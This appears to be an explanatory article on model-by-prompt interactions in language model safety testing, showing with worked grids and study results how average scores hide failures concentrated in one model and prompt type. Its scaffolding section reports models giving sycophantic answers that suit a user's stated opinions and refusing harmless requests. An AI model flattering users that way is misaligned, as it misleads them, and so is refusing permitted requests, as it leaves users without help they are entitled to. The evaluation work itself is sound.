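# Model-by-prompt interactions in language model safety tests, and the concentrated failures that average scores hide

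## What is a model-by-prompt interaction?

Before releasing a large language model, and often afterward, developers and outside testers send it hundreds or thousands of prompts (written inputs) that ask for something harmful, and count how often it gives an unsafe response. They usually publish the result as one percentage per model. That percentage depends on how safe the model is in general and how hard the prompts are to handle safely. But a model may also fail on one kind of prompt far more often than you would expect from its overall record and the general difficulty of that prompt. Statisticians call this an interaction, or a model-by-prompt interaction when the two factors are the model and the prompt.

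The concept is much older than language models. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) introduces it with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. If the increases from asbestos and smoking added up, the last figure would be about 1.5%. The remaining 3 percentage points come from the combination of the two.

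### From a response to a table

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, software draws one of them, and the process repeats until the response is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and harmful instructions on the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely piece. Testers often set it to zero so that the software always takes the most likely piece, but Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

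A judge, either a person or (more often) another language model, then reads the response and labels it safe or unsafe. A response labeled unsafe counts as a failure, and the failure rate is the share of responses that fail. For example, 3 failures in 150 responses is a failure rate of 2%.

To compare models, testers can put these rates in a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt type, meaning a group of prompts that share some feature. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories, including hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and each could be a column. Each cell in the table contains one model's failure rate on one prompt type.

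The rates in the table can be compared fairly only if every model received the same prompts, which statisticians call a crossed design. Otherwise a high rate in one row might come from harder questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed six models with four benchmarks and four scaffolds (software around a model that splits up tasks or combines several calls), for 60,112 responses in all. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models and crossed user questions with system prompts, the standing instructions placed ahead of the question. The system prompts came from eight families of instructions, each written at three levels of clarity with three variants per level. Within each test item only the system prompt changed, so a change in a model's behaviour could not come from a change in the question.

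Besides crossing models with prompts, testers need repeated responses in each cell to tell an interaction from random variation. With a single response per cell, both are part of what remains after accounting for the overall effects of the model and the prompt. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) proves that, in designs with four crossed factors and one observation per cell, the variance of the highest-order interaction cannot be separated from the residual variance.

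### The parts of a cell

The standard way to take such a table apart is to write each cell as a sum of four terms:

failure rate of the cell = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction

The overall average is the mean of all cells. The model effect is the distance from that average to the mean of the model's row, and the prompt effect is the distance from it to the mean of the prompt type's column; these two are the main effects. The interaction is what remains. In symbols, with $i$ for the model and $j$ for the prompt type,

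$$p_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + (\alpha\beta)_{ij}$$

Messing writes the score of a language model test in the same form, with further terms for temperature and for random noise.

A hypothetical grid of four models and five prompt types shows how the sum works. Model C fails on half of fraud prompts, and every other cell has a failure rate of 2%.

| | Weapons | Fraud | Self-harm | Hate speech | Privacy | Row mean |
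|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Model B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Model C | 2% | 50% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 11.6% |
| Model D | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Column mean | 2% | 14% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4.4% |

The overall average failure rate is 4.4%. Model C's mean of 11.6% is 7.2 percentage points higher, and the mean for fraud prompts, 14%, is 9.6 points higher. From these figures alone, one would expect model C to fail on 4.4 + 7.2 + 9.6 = 21.2% of fraud prompts. It fails on 50%, so the interaction is the difference, 28.8 percentage points.

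One bad cell, model C on fraud, raises the mean failure rates of both model C and fraud. On the other four types, model C is exactly as safe as the other models, and the other three models handle fraud as well as any other type. The main effects therefore don't show that model C is generally weaker or that fraud is generally harder. The bad cell also produces negative interactions in cells where nothing unusual happened. Model C's interaction on weapons prompts is −7.2 points, and model A's on fraud is −9.6, because the overall mean and main effects add up to more failures than occurred there. These negative values aren't evidence of special safety, since the interactions in every row and column must add up to zero.

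A different formula avoids the problem by starting from an ordinary cell instead of the average. VanderWeele and Knol define the interaction between two factors as $p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$, which is the rate with both factors present, minus the rate with each alone, plus the rate with neither. With model A and weapons prompts as the baseline, model C's interaction on fraud is 50 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 48 points. Both 48 and 28.8 are correct, but 48 is the distance from a typical cell and 28.8 is the distance from what the averages predict, so readers should check which kind of interaction a published test reports.

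### Interactions of size and of direction

Suppose switching from one prompt type to another raises one model's failure rate from 2% to 6% and another's from 2% to 20%. This is an interaction of size, because both models get worse but by different amounts. Some general advice still holds, since the second prompt type is more dangerous whichever model a company uses.

Suppose model E fails on 2% of medical prompts and 10% of legal prompts, while model F fails on 10% of medical prompts and 4% of legal ones. Switching from medical to legal prompts raises model E's failure rate and lowers model F's. VanderWeele and Knol call this a qualitative or "crossover" interaction. On average model E is slightly safer, at 6% against 7%, but a law firm that chose it for that reason would get two and a half times as many failures on its legal prompts as with model F.

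Reversals do occur between real models, at least in tests of accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of well-known benchmarks without changing their meaning, and measured how much accuracy each model lost under the worst alteration of each kind. Across six multiple-choice tests, stray characters around the prompt reduced accuracy by an average of 0.77% for GPT-5 and 16.47% for the small open model Qwen-8b. Paraphrasing hurt GPT-5 more, reducing its accuracy by 5.66%, compared with 0.60% for Qwen-8b. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more fragile than usual.) A single alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. These results concern wrong answers, not unsafe ones, so they don't establish how large the effect is in safety tests, but they do show that which model is more robust can depend on the kind of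 disturbance.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the unit of measurement. The main alternative to percentage points is the odds of failure, which is the number of failures for each safe response. A failure rate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02, and a rate of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds (log-odds), because multiplying the odds by a number then becomes adding to the log-odds.

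If a type of prompt multiplies the odds of failure by 5.44 for two models, a model that fails on 2% of ordinary prompts will fail on 10% of the new type, and a model that fails on 20% will fail on about 58%. In percentage points, the interaction is large, because the first model's failure rate rises by 8 points and the second's by nearly 38. In log-odds, there is no interaction, because both models rise by 1.69. As a ratio of the new failure rate to the ordinary one, the interaction is reversed, because the first model's rate is multiplied by five and the second's by less than three.

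Interactions depend on the scale in other fields too. In the lung cancer data, smoking and asbestos together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects but less than the product, so VanderWeele and Knol find a positive interaction in differences and a negative one in ratios. They also report that if two factors both affect an outcome and don't interact in differences, they must interact in ratios, and vice versa. So a claim that a model and a prompt type "interact" is not very informative unless it specifies the scale. The choice of scale can also matter in practice. When Messing analysed answers to the general-knowledge test MMLU, the wording of the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score on the ordinary scale and 6.1% in log-odds.

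The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points are the right scale for estimating how much harm a model will do or deciding where to spend a limited safety budget. If the two models above each receive 10,000 prompts of the new type, the first will produce 800 extra failures and the second almost 3,800, whatever the odds ratios are. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about public health, where removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives even though the risk ratio for asbestos is higher among non-smokers.

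Log-odds are more useful for asking whether a model has a weakness peculiar to one prompt type. In the example, the second model seems to be weak in general, since the new type raises its log-odds of failure no more than it raises the first model's. A developer might reasonably respond with broader safety training rather than a patch for that one type. This reading assumes that equal steps in log-odds correspond to equal effects inside the model, which nobody has established. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) raise the same difficulty for experimental psychology in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. Building on a 1978 article by Geoff Loftus, they explain that a change of scale can remove an interaction without a crossover, so such an interaction permits no firm conclusion about the hidden process behind the scores.

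If a prompt type makes one model worse and another better, the interaction appears in percentage points, in log-odds and on any other scale that keeps the rates in the same order. The bad cell in the four-by-five grid also produces an interaction on every such scale, although no effect in the grid reverses direction. Fraud prompts multiply model C's odds of failure by 49 and leave the other three models' odds unchanged, and no rescaling that preserves order can make a rise equal to no change.

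Both scales behave oddly near 0% and 100%, which is a problem because most cells in a safety test of a modern model are near 0%. The same 5.44-fold increase in odds that added 38 percentage points to a model at 20% adds less than half a point to a model at 0.1%, so a very safe model can seem unaffected by a prompt type that affects it just as strongly in log-odds. The simple sum of averages can also give impossible rates, such as a −0.4% failure rate for model A on weapons prompts in the grid.

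Log-odds cannot produce an impossible rate, but they magnify small differences between very low rates. A rise from 1 failure in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for as much as a rise from 33% to 50%, and a cell with no failures has log-odds of minus infinity. When failures are this rare, one mistaken label from a judge can create what looks like a large interaction. It seems sensible to report the raw counts next to either figure.

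### Three meanings of "prompt"

So far, "prompt" has meant three things, and an interaction can arise at each level. A single prompt is one request, such as a request for help with forging a doctor's prescription. Its surface form is how that request is written, for example in English or Swahili, with or without typing errors, or as a question about the present or the past. A prompt type is a group of prompts that may share a subject (all fraud requests) or a form (everything in Swahili).

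A model can therefore have trouble with one request however people phrase it, with one phrasing of a request that it otherwise refuses, or with a whole class of requests. Messing's equation has separate terms for the first two, the interaction of model and item and the interaction of model and wording. Romanou and colleagues make a similar distinction within each model, between questions it gets consistently right or wrong and questions where the outcome changes with the wording. They ran each version only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance. The division also assumes that the rewordings ask the same question. They checked this with a language model as judge and with three expert annotators for the riskiest alterations, and found that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

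Results at one level do not carry over to another. For a type with 50 prompts, a type-level table shows the same 2% whether the model fails on each prompt once in 50 runs or fails every time on one prompt and never on the other 49.

Fifty fraud prompts are also only a small sample of the fraud requests that people could write, and another team would have written a different fifty. Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades, since they too choose the words and pictures they show their subjects. In 1973 Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, made the classic objection that researchers treated their participants as a sample but their test items as if no others existed. On his web page *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, Clark describes the resulting statistical claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social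 psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) later offered a general remedy, which was to use mixed models that treat participants and test materials as crossed random factors.

Messing applies this to language models, with one change. He treats items and wordings as random draws from a larger supply but treats the models as fixed, because testers usually choose them on purpose and do not want to generalise to a population of models. Each response is also a random draw. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a study with one response per prompt repeats the old error, since chance variation in that response can look like an effect of the prompt.

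A claim about a prompt type needs evidence from many different prompts, and running the same few prompts more times cannot replace it. A team that sends ten fraud prompts to a model a thousand times each will know the failure rates of those ten prompts very precisely, but its evidence about fraud will still come from only ten prompts.

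## Why can a good average hide a concentrated failure?

Suppose a team has tested enough prompts to know the failure rate in every cell exactly. If it publishes only one number per model, readers still can't tell whether a model's failures are scattered across all prompt types or gathered in one. That number, the aggregate score, is usually a weighted mean:

$$S = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

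Here $p_j$ is the model's failure rate on prompt type $j$, $w_j$ is the weight of that type, and the weights add up to 1. Very different sets of failure rates can give the same weighted sum.

Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on twenty prompt types of equal weight. The "even" model fails on 4.4% of prompts of every type. The "uneven" model fails on 2% of prompts in nineteen types and 50% in the twentieth. Its average failure rate is (19 × 2 + 50) / 20 = 4.4%, the same as the even model's.

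### One score, different users

People who use a model for work may send it the same kind of prompt every day. Suppose twenty people each send twenty prompts of a single type, and each person's type is different.

| | Expected failures in 20 prompts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Even model, any type | 0.88 | 59% |
| Uneven model, one of the nineteen ordinary types | 0.4 | 33% |
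| Uneven model, the twentieth type | 10 | over 99.99% |

Both models produce 17.6 expected failures across the group. Nineteen of the twenty people are better off with the uneven model than with the even one, but the twentieth gets an unsafe response half the time.

Someone who wants harmful help has a stronger reason to keep returning to one type of prompt, because attempts of that type succeed. Getting one unsafe response takes about 23 attempts on average with the even model, whatever the type, but only two with the uneven model for a person who knows its weak type.

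These figures are calculated as if every response were an independent draw at the type's failure rate. If the 50% comes from half the prompts failing every time, a person who repeats a single prompt will see it fail every time or never.

### How the weights decide the score

The uneven model's score is 2% plus 48 percentage points times the weak type's share of the test. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are of the weak type, it scores about 2.5%, and if 200 are, it scores 11.6%. The even model scores 4.4% whatever the mix. The uneven model therefore looks safer than the even one when the weak type makes up less than 5% of the test, and more dangerous when it makes up more.

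A team can set these weights without meaning to. If it averages over all prompts, each type counts in proportion to its number of prompts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with between 200 and 1,318 usable prompts each. Averaging over all 5,067 prompts would give the largest benchmark 26% of the weight and the smallest 4%. Averaging the eight benchmark scores would give each benchmark 12.5%. Neither choice is wrong, but a model with trouble on the largest benchmark would look considerably worse in the average over prompts.

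### Four ways of hiding a failure

Averaging over prompt types hid the uneven model's weakness, and averaging over the prompts within a type can hide a weakness too. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) first tested models with only a few responses per prompt, as ordinary benchmarks do, and scored them by category of risk. Every model gave at least one harmful response, but so rarely that the category scores stayed high. The failures came from a small number of prompts.

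An average over models can hide a failure when a change makes some models worse and others better. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, one scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions, an average gain of one point across the two models. Effects can also cancel across prompts. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which irrelevant context improved results on some items and worsened them on others. Mean accuracy hardly changed, but results on the worst-affected items fell substantially.

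When an average includes tests that nearly every model passes, failures on the other tests affect it less. Suppose two models fail 10% and 40% of a difficult test, a gap of 30 points. If the testers add four easy tests on which both models fail 2% of the time, the averages become 3.6% and 9.6%, and the gap shrinks to 6 points, even though both models still fail the difult test as often as before. This matters for HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks hosted at Stanford, because *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found average pass rates of 92% to 94% on three of its datasets and 67% on a fourth. Easy tests may still be worth running because a weak new model could fail them, but including them makes an average less useful for comparing strong models.

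Averaging benchmarks that measure different things is more of a problem, because doing better on one may mean doing worse on another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 134 models on tests of whether they refuse harmful requests and on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Ability on two of the main refusal tests correlated at −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones as well.

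A model that refuses everything would score 100% on each of three refusal tests and 0% on one test of harmless requests, for an average of 75%. It would beat a model that scores 72% on all four, even though it is useless. With only one test of each kind, it would average 50% and rank well below the other model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to unweighted averages because several similar benchmarks give one behaviour extra weight, and because the average hides the trade-off between kinds of error. They conclude that any combined score contains a judgment about how much each outcome matters.

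The proportion of harmful requests in a test has a similar effect. As *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* points out, a test favors permissive models if most of its requests are safe and cautious models if most are unsafe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that take actions with software tools) produce contradictory rankings. Averaging such benchmarks produces a single ranking, but its order may depend on which ones the testers included.

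### Small variance shares and large failures

Researchers can also summarise a crossed test by splitting the variance, which measures how far outcomes spread around their average, among the factors and their interactions. The variance share of a factor or interaction is the fraction of the total that it accounts for. The model-by-prompt interaction can have a share of only 2% even when one model has a serious weakness that the others lack.

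A hypothetical grid of ten models and fifty prompt types shows why that conclusion can be wrong. Every cell has a failure rate of 2%, except for one at 50%, and every cell contains the same number of responses. Count each failure as 1 and each safe response as 0. The overall average is

$$\mu = 0.02 + \frac{0.48}{500} = 0.02096$$

and the variance of a single outcome, as for any variable that is either 0 or 1, is

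$$\mu(1-\mu) = 0.02096 \times 0.97904 = 0.02052$$

The bad cell raises its model's mean to 0.0296 and its prompt type's mean to 0.068. Given the overall mean of 0.02096, the predicted failure rate for that cell is 0.0296 + 0.068 − 0.02096 = 0.0766, or 7.7%. Its actual rate is 50%, so its interaction is 50 − 7.7 = 42.3 percentage points. The other cells have small interactions too, as in the smaller grid with model C.

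| Cells | Number | Interaction in each (points) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bad cell | 1 | +42.3 | 0.1792 |
| Same model, other types | 49 | −0.9 | 0.0037 |
| Same type, other models | 9 | −4.7 | 0.0199 |
| All others | 441 | +0.1 | 0.0004 |
| Total | 500 | | 0.2032 |

Dividing the total by 500 gives an interaction variance of 0.000406, and

$$\frac{0.000406}{0.02052} \approx 0.020$$

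The interaction therefore accounts for about 2.0% of the variance in single outcomes, compared with 0.04% for differences between models' average rates and 0.22% for differences between types. The remaining 97.8% is chance variation within cells, since individual failures are unpredictable even in a cell with a known failure rate of 2%.

The interaction's share is small partly because of this chance variation and partly because the bad cell holds only one response in 500. Even if every response in that cell failed, the share would be only 7.9%.

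The same puzzle comes up in baseball, where an at bat also has two outcomes, a hit or no hit. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated that differences in skill among major league batters explain about a third of 1% of the variance in the outcome of a single at bat. When he asked students and faculty in Yale's psychology department to estimate the figure, the median of 61 answers was 25%. He explained that skill matters little in one at bat, but its effects accumulate over a season. If his formula is extended to averages over 500 at bats, skill explains about 61% of the variance.

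In medicine too, an effect that explains a small share of the variance can matter. *r squared of 1* (2012), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 60%. The treatment explains only 1% of the variance in who lives, but it saves one in ten of the patients who receive it.

Accumulation has the same effect in the grid as in baseball. If testers collect 100 responses per cell and look at the variance of the measured failure rates instead of single outcomes, the interaction's expected share rises from 2.0% to about 62%. With the exact rates, the share would be 88%, and the main effects that the bad cell creates would make up the rest. All three figures describe the same models, so a variance share means little unless researchers specify which total variance they divided by.

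A variance share also doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated. Another grid of ten models and fifty types could have a chessboard pattern, with dark cells failing 4.11% of the time and light cells 0.08%. The overall average would again be 2.1%, and the interaction would again account for 2.0% of the variance in single outcomes. But the worst cell would fail about 4% of the time, compared with 50% in the first grid.

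### Hard domains and uneven models in the Aymara matrix

Real tests include some prompt types that are hard for every model and others that only particular models handle badly. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, July 2025) reports results for 20 commercial models in ten safety domains. Contreras works for Aymara AI, whose software wrote the prompts and scored the responses, and the paper is partly a demonstration of that software.

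The software generated 25 prompts for each domain, and every model answered each prompt once. Contreras dropped 24 prompts because the scoring was inconsistent, leaving 4,520 responses to 226 prompts. A response counted as a failure if the software classified it as breaking the written policy for its domain. Refusals counted as safe. A human rater checked 226 responses and gave the same verdict as the software on 93% of them.

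The average safety score was 73.2%, but single cells ranged from 8.7% to 100%. Much of that range has nothing to do with differences between models. All the models were weak on privacy and impersonation, which is a main effect of the domain. The average score there was 24.3%, and even the best model reached only 45.5%.

Part of that effect may come from the policy's strict rule against content falsely attributed to real people. One of the failures was a song lyric that Gemini 2.5 Pro invented and presented as a leak from Adele's next album. Contreras acknowledges that developers may regard impersonation of public figures as creative or satirical.

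Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average, 86.2%, but scored 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. Contreras cites this as an example of a vulnerability that the average hides. The failure rate is high, but the weakness isn't specific to that model. Adding the model's average to the category average and subtracting the overall average gives an expected score of 86.2 + 24.3 − 73.2 = 37.3%. Claude Haiku 3.5 did about 8 points better than that, a difference of roughly two prompts.

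Cohere's Command R is a better example of a concentrated failure. It had the lowest overall average, 52.4%, and models averaged 60.0% on sexually explicit content, so its expected score there was about 39%. It scored 8.7% (2 safe responses out of 23), about 30 points lower, while at least one other model got a perfect score in that domain.

The published test statistics allow the same separation for the whole matrix. Differences between domains account for about 64% of the variance between cells, and differences between models for 15%. The remaining 21% combines interactions, chance and scoring errors. (These shares concern cell rates, so they aren't comparable with the 2.0% for single outcomes in the hypothetical grid.) If each response were an independent draw at its cell's failure rate, chance would contribute roughly 8 of the 21 percentage points. Interactions and scoring errors would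 contribute the other 13 or so, nearly as much as the differences between models.

Combining these sources of variation also makes models harder to compare. Contreras found no significant difference between any two models' averages and attributed this to having only ten scores per model. But the analysis also treated the gaps between easy and hard domains as noise. Accounting for these gaps would raise the F statistic, which compares the differences between models with the background variation, from 1.68 to about 6.4.

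### When an average is the right number

An average is the right figure for estimating how many failures a specified mix of prompts will produce. If a company's users spread their prompts equally over the twenty types in the first example, either the even or the uneven model will fail on about 4,400 of every 100,000 prompts. The company needs this number to decide how many people to hire to deal with the consequences. If every failure costs the same, the company has no reason to prefer either model.

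A different company may have a different mix of prompts. If 30% of its prompts belong to the weak type, the uneven model's failure rate will be 16.4%. The company can easily calculate this if the testers published the failure rate for each type, but not from the 4.4% average alone. If the company is more concerned about its worst-served users than about the total, it needs a measure other than the mean, such as the failure rate in the worst cell.

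Testers should also state which prompts the average covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out statistical methods for this. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider population.

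Even with a fixed set of questions, the same average can hide different patterns of failure. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% correct on each of two reasoning tasks. Performance varied more from question to question on word problems about simple tables than on logic problems, but the models were more consistent when they answered the same table question again. Trying again after a wrong answer is therefore more likely to help on a logic problem than on one of the hard table questions.

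## How large are these interactions when several models get the same prompts?

In the Aymara matrix, interactions and scoring errors together made up about 13% of the variance between cells, but each cell held only 20-odd responses. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras of Harvard University, is a much larger crossed test, with 60,112 scored responses. It tested six models, all versions available in February 2026, under four conditions, a direct call and three scaffolds. The figures below come from the revision of 1 October 2026. An earlier version detected refusals by keywords, a method Gringras abandoned after finding it could reverse results.

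The study uses four benchmarks. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias, often with passages too vague to support an answer, and TruthfulQA (817 questions) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Another 500 questions test sycophancy by describing a user with certain opinions, and the model fails if it picks the answer that suits the user. The last 500 prompts, from XSTest and OR-Bench, include 375 harmless requests and 125 harmful ones, and a model fails if it refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. A failure in this study is therefore usually a biased, false or flattering answer, and few of the prompts are harmful requests.

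The first scaffold, ReAct, lets the model work in steps with a calculator, a text search and a notepad. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the draft answer and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers.

### Variance shares in the scaffolding study

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of responses were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The variance share of the scaffold follows almost directly from these four numbers. Their mean is 73.65%, and the squares of their distances from it average 0.00086 (with percentages written as fractions). A single outcome with that mean has a variance of 0.7365 × 0.2635 = 0.194. Therefore

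$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{variance of the factor's averages}}{\text{total variance}} \approx \frac{0.00086}{0.194} \approx 0.4\%$$

*Safety Under Scaffolding* gives 0.5%, even though one of the scaffolds cost 7.3 points.

The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variance, the interaction of model and benchmark for 1.9%, and the interaction of scaffold and benchmark for 1.5%. Differences between the models' overall scores seem to matter less than which benchmarks each model does unusually well or badly on. Across the four conditions, the five models with results on every benchmark averaged between 66.8% (DeepSeek V3.2) and 80.5% (Claude Opus 4.6), and by a rough calculation the differences between these averages account for a little over 1% of the variance.

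### Testing for the interaction

To check whether scaffolds affect some models differently from others, Gringras used a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a safe response. In the simple version, each scaffold shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every model. The fuller version lets the shift vary by model, which takes (4 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 15 extra terms. A Wald test combines those terms into one number:

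$$W = \hat{b}^{\top}\hat{V}^{-1}\hat{b}$$

Here $\hat{b}$ is the list of estimated terms and $\hat{V}$ contains their variances and covariances. With only one term, $W$ would be the squared ratio of the estimate to its standard error. If there were no interaction, $W$ would average 15 and exceed 25 about one time in twenty, but it was 493.2.

A large $W$ is evidence that an interaction exists, but it doesn't measure its size, since even small differences can produce a large $W$ with 60,000 responses. Gringras also had to discard 2,000 responses to the sycophancy questions because they came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's scaffold effects therefore come from a different mix of benchmarks than the other models' effects, and part of the 493.2 may reflect that. But when he ran the test on the sycophancy questions alone with the other five models, $W$ was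 183.9 with 12 terms, and chance would rarely produce more than 21.

### Opposite effects on the same questions

The scores below are percentages of safe responses, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Model | All benchmarks, direct | Change under map-reduce | Sycophancy, direct | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −15.5 | 49.0 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −6.9 | 42.5 | +3.3 |
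| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | −15.1 | 34.6 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −6.1 | 32.2 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +0.9 | 11.0 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | +0.8 | no data | no data |

Map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy score by only +0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, because opposite shifts in Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 largely cancelled out. Opus resisted the user's opinion more often than GPT-5.2 when called directly, but GPT-5.2 led by 13.6 points under map-reduce. A team that chose Opus over GPT-5.2 for its direct score and then deployed it with map-reduce would have ended up with the more sycophantic of the two.

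Map-reduce also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 38 points to 16, so Llama 4's gain isn't a sign that it had become especially independent. Llama 4 still failed about 70% of the questions.

Map-reduce lowered the models' TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points on average, but it lowered DeepSeek's by 37.8. The combined XSTest and OR-Bench score rose by 8.4 points, largely because models refused fewer harmless requests. That increase hid a more worrying change in Llama 4, which failed to refuse 5.6% of the harmful requests when called directly and 16.8% under map-reduce, although with 125 harmful requests this is only 14 more failures.

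### Answer options lost on the way

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and much of map-reduce's damage occurs because the model usually drops the answer options when it splits a question into sub-questions. The last call receives the original question with its options, along with partial answers that the earlier calls produced without them. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the questions before the split, but in only 8 of the 423 sub-questions after it.

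He then restored the options to every sub-question for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

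For Opus, nearly all the loss disappeared. The scaffold had made the test harder without making the model more biased or less truthful in any deep sense. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the loss. On a similar set of 200 questions, asking the models to reason step by step without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by between 5.5 and 30.0 points.

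The recovery differed between models, though, so missing options can't explain everything. The 40% for GPT-5.2 is also very uncertain, with an interval from 4% to 67%. The repaired prompts also told the model to consider the options, so restoring them wasn't the only change. Gringras describes the overall loss as real in practice, because anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold will see it, but he doesn't treat it as a straightforward measure of the models' safety.

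He didn't try the repair on the sycophancy questions, so the split between Opus and Llama 4 is harder to explain. One possible cause is that some sub-questions repeat the user's opinions. Opus resisted the user in only 18.7% of cases where its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated views, compared with 46.0% of the others. Such mentions occurred in about half of Opus's cases and a quarter of Llama 4's. But DeepSeek repeated the user's views most often (58%) and lost only 4.2 points. Opus's two rates also come from different questions, which may have differed in other ways.

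### Multiple choice and open answers

Because of the missing options, Gringras compared the question formats separately. He gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form, for 4,400 responses. On sycophancy, the average score was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without. Open answers also scored higher on BBQ (99.2% against 94.3%) and TruthfulQA (85.0% against 79.3%), but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

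The gap between formats depended heavily on the model. On sycophancy, Opus scored 32.9 points higher when it answered freely than in multiple choice, while GPT-5.2 scored only 2.9 points higher. GPT-5.2 was the best of the five models in multiple choice, at 57.1%, but Opus was the best in open form, at 75.0%. These scores come from 70 questions, each answered twice per format, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones, so some of the gap may come from the judge. Gringras also designed this comparison after seeing the main results and labels it exploratory.

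Another of his experiments shows large differences between models without any loss of options. Every version made the same four calls, and only the instructions for reviewing the draft changed. With instructions to look hard for signs of bias, Opus's accuracy on 300 BBQ questions was 2.3 points lower than with a direct call, and Mistral's was 22.0 points lower. Accuracy fell mostly on questions where the passage contained the answer, because models began to reply that it couldn't be determined. A matching instruction about misconceptions improved TruthfulQA scores by 0.4 points for Opus and 18.7 for Llama 4. Opus had little room to improve, since it started at 98.3%.

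### How far a single score generalises

A company that wants one safety score per model needs to know whether the score would rank the models similarly under other test conditions. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, expresses this as a coefficient called G. For models tested on several benchmarks, its simplest form is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mb}/n_b}$$

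where $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance of the lasting differences between models, $\sigma^2_{mb}$ is the variance of the interaction between model and benchmark (including chance), and $n_b$ is the number of benchmarks. Suppose the models differ with a standard deviation of 2 points and the interaction has a standard deviation of 4. With four benchmarks, G is 4 / (4 + 16/4) = 0.5. With sixteen, it is 4 / (4 + 16/16) = 0.8, because the peculiarities of individual benchmarks average out. When a design has further factors, such as scaffolds, each one adds its own interaction with the model to the denominator.

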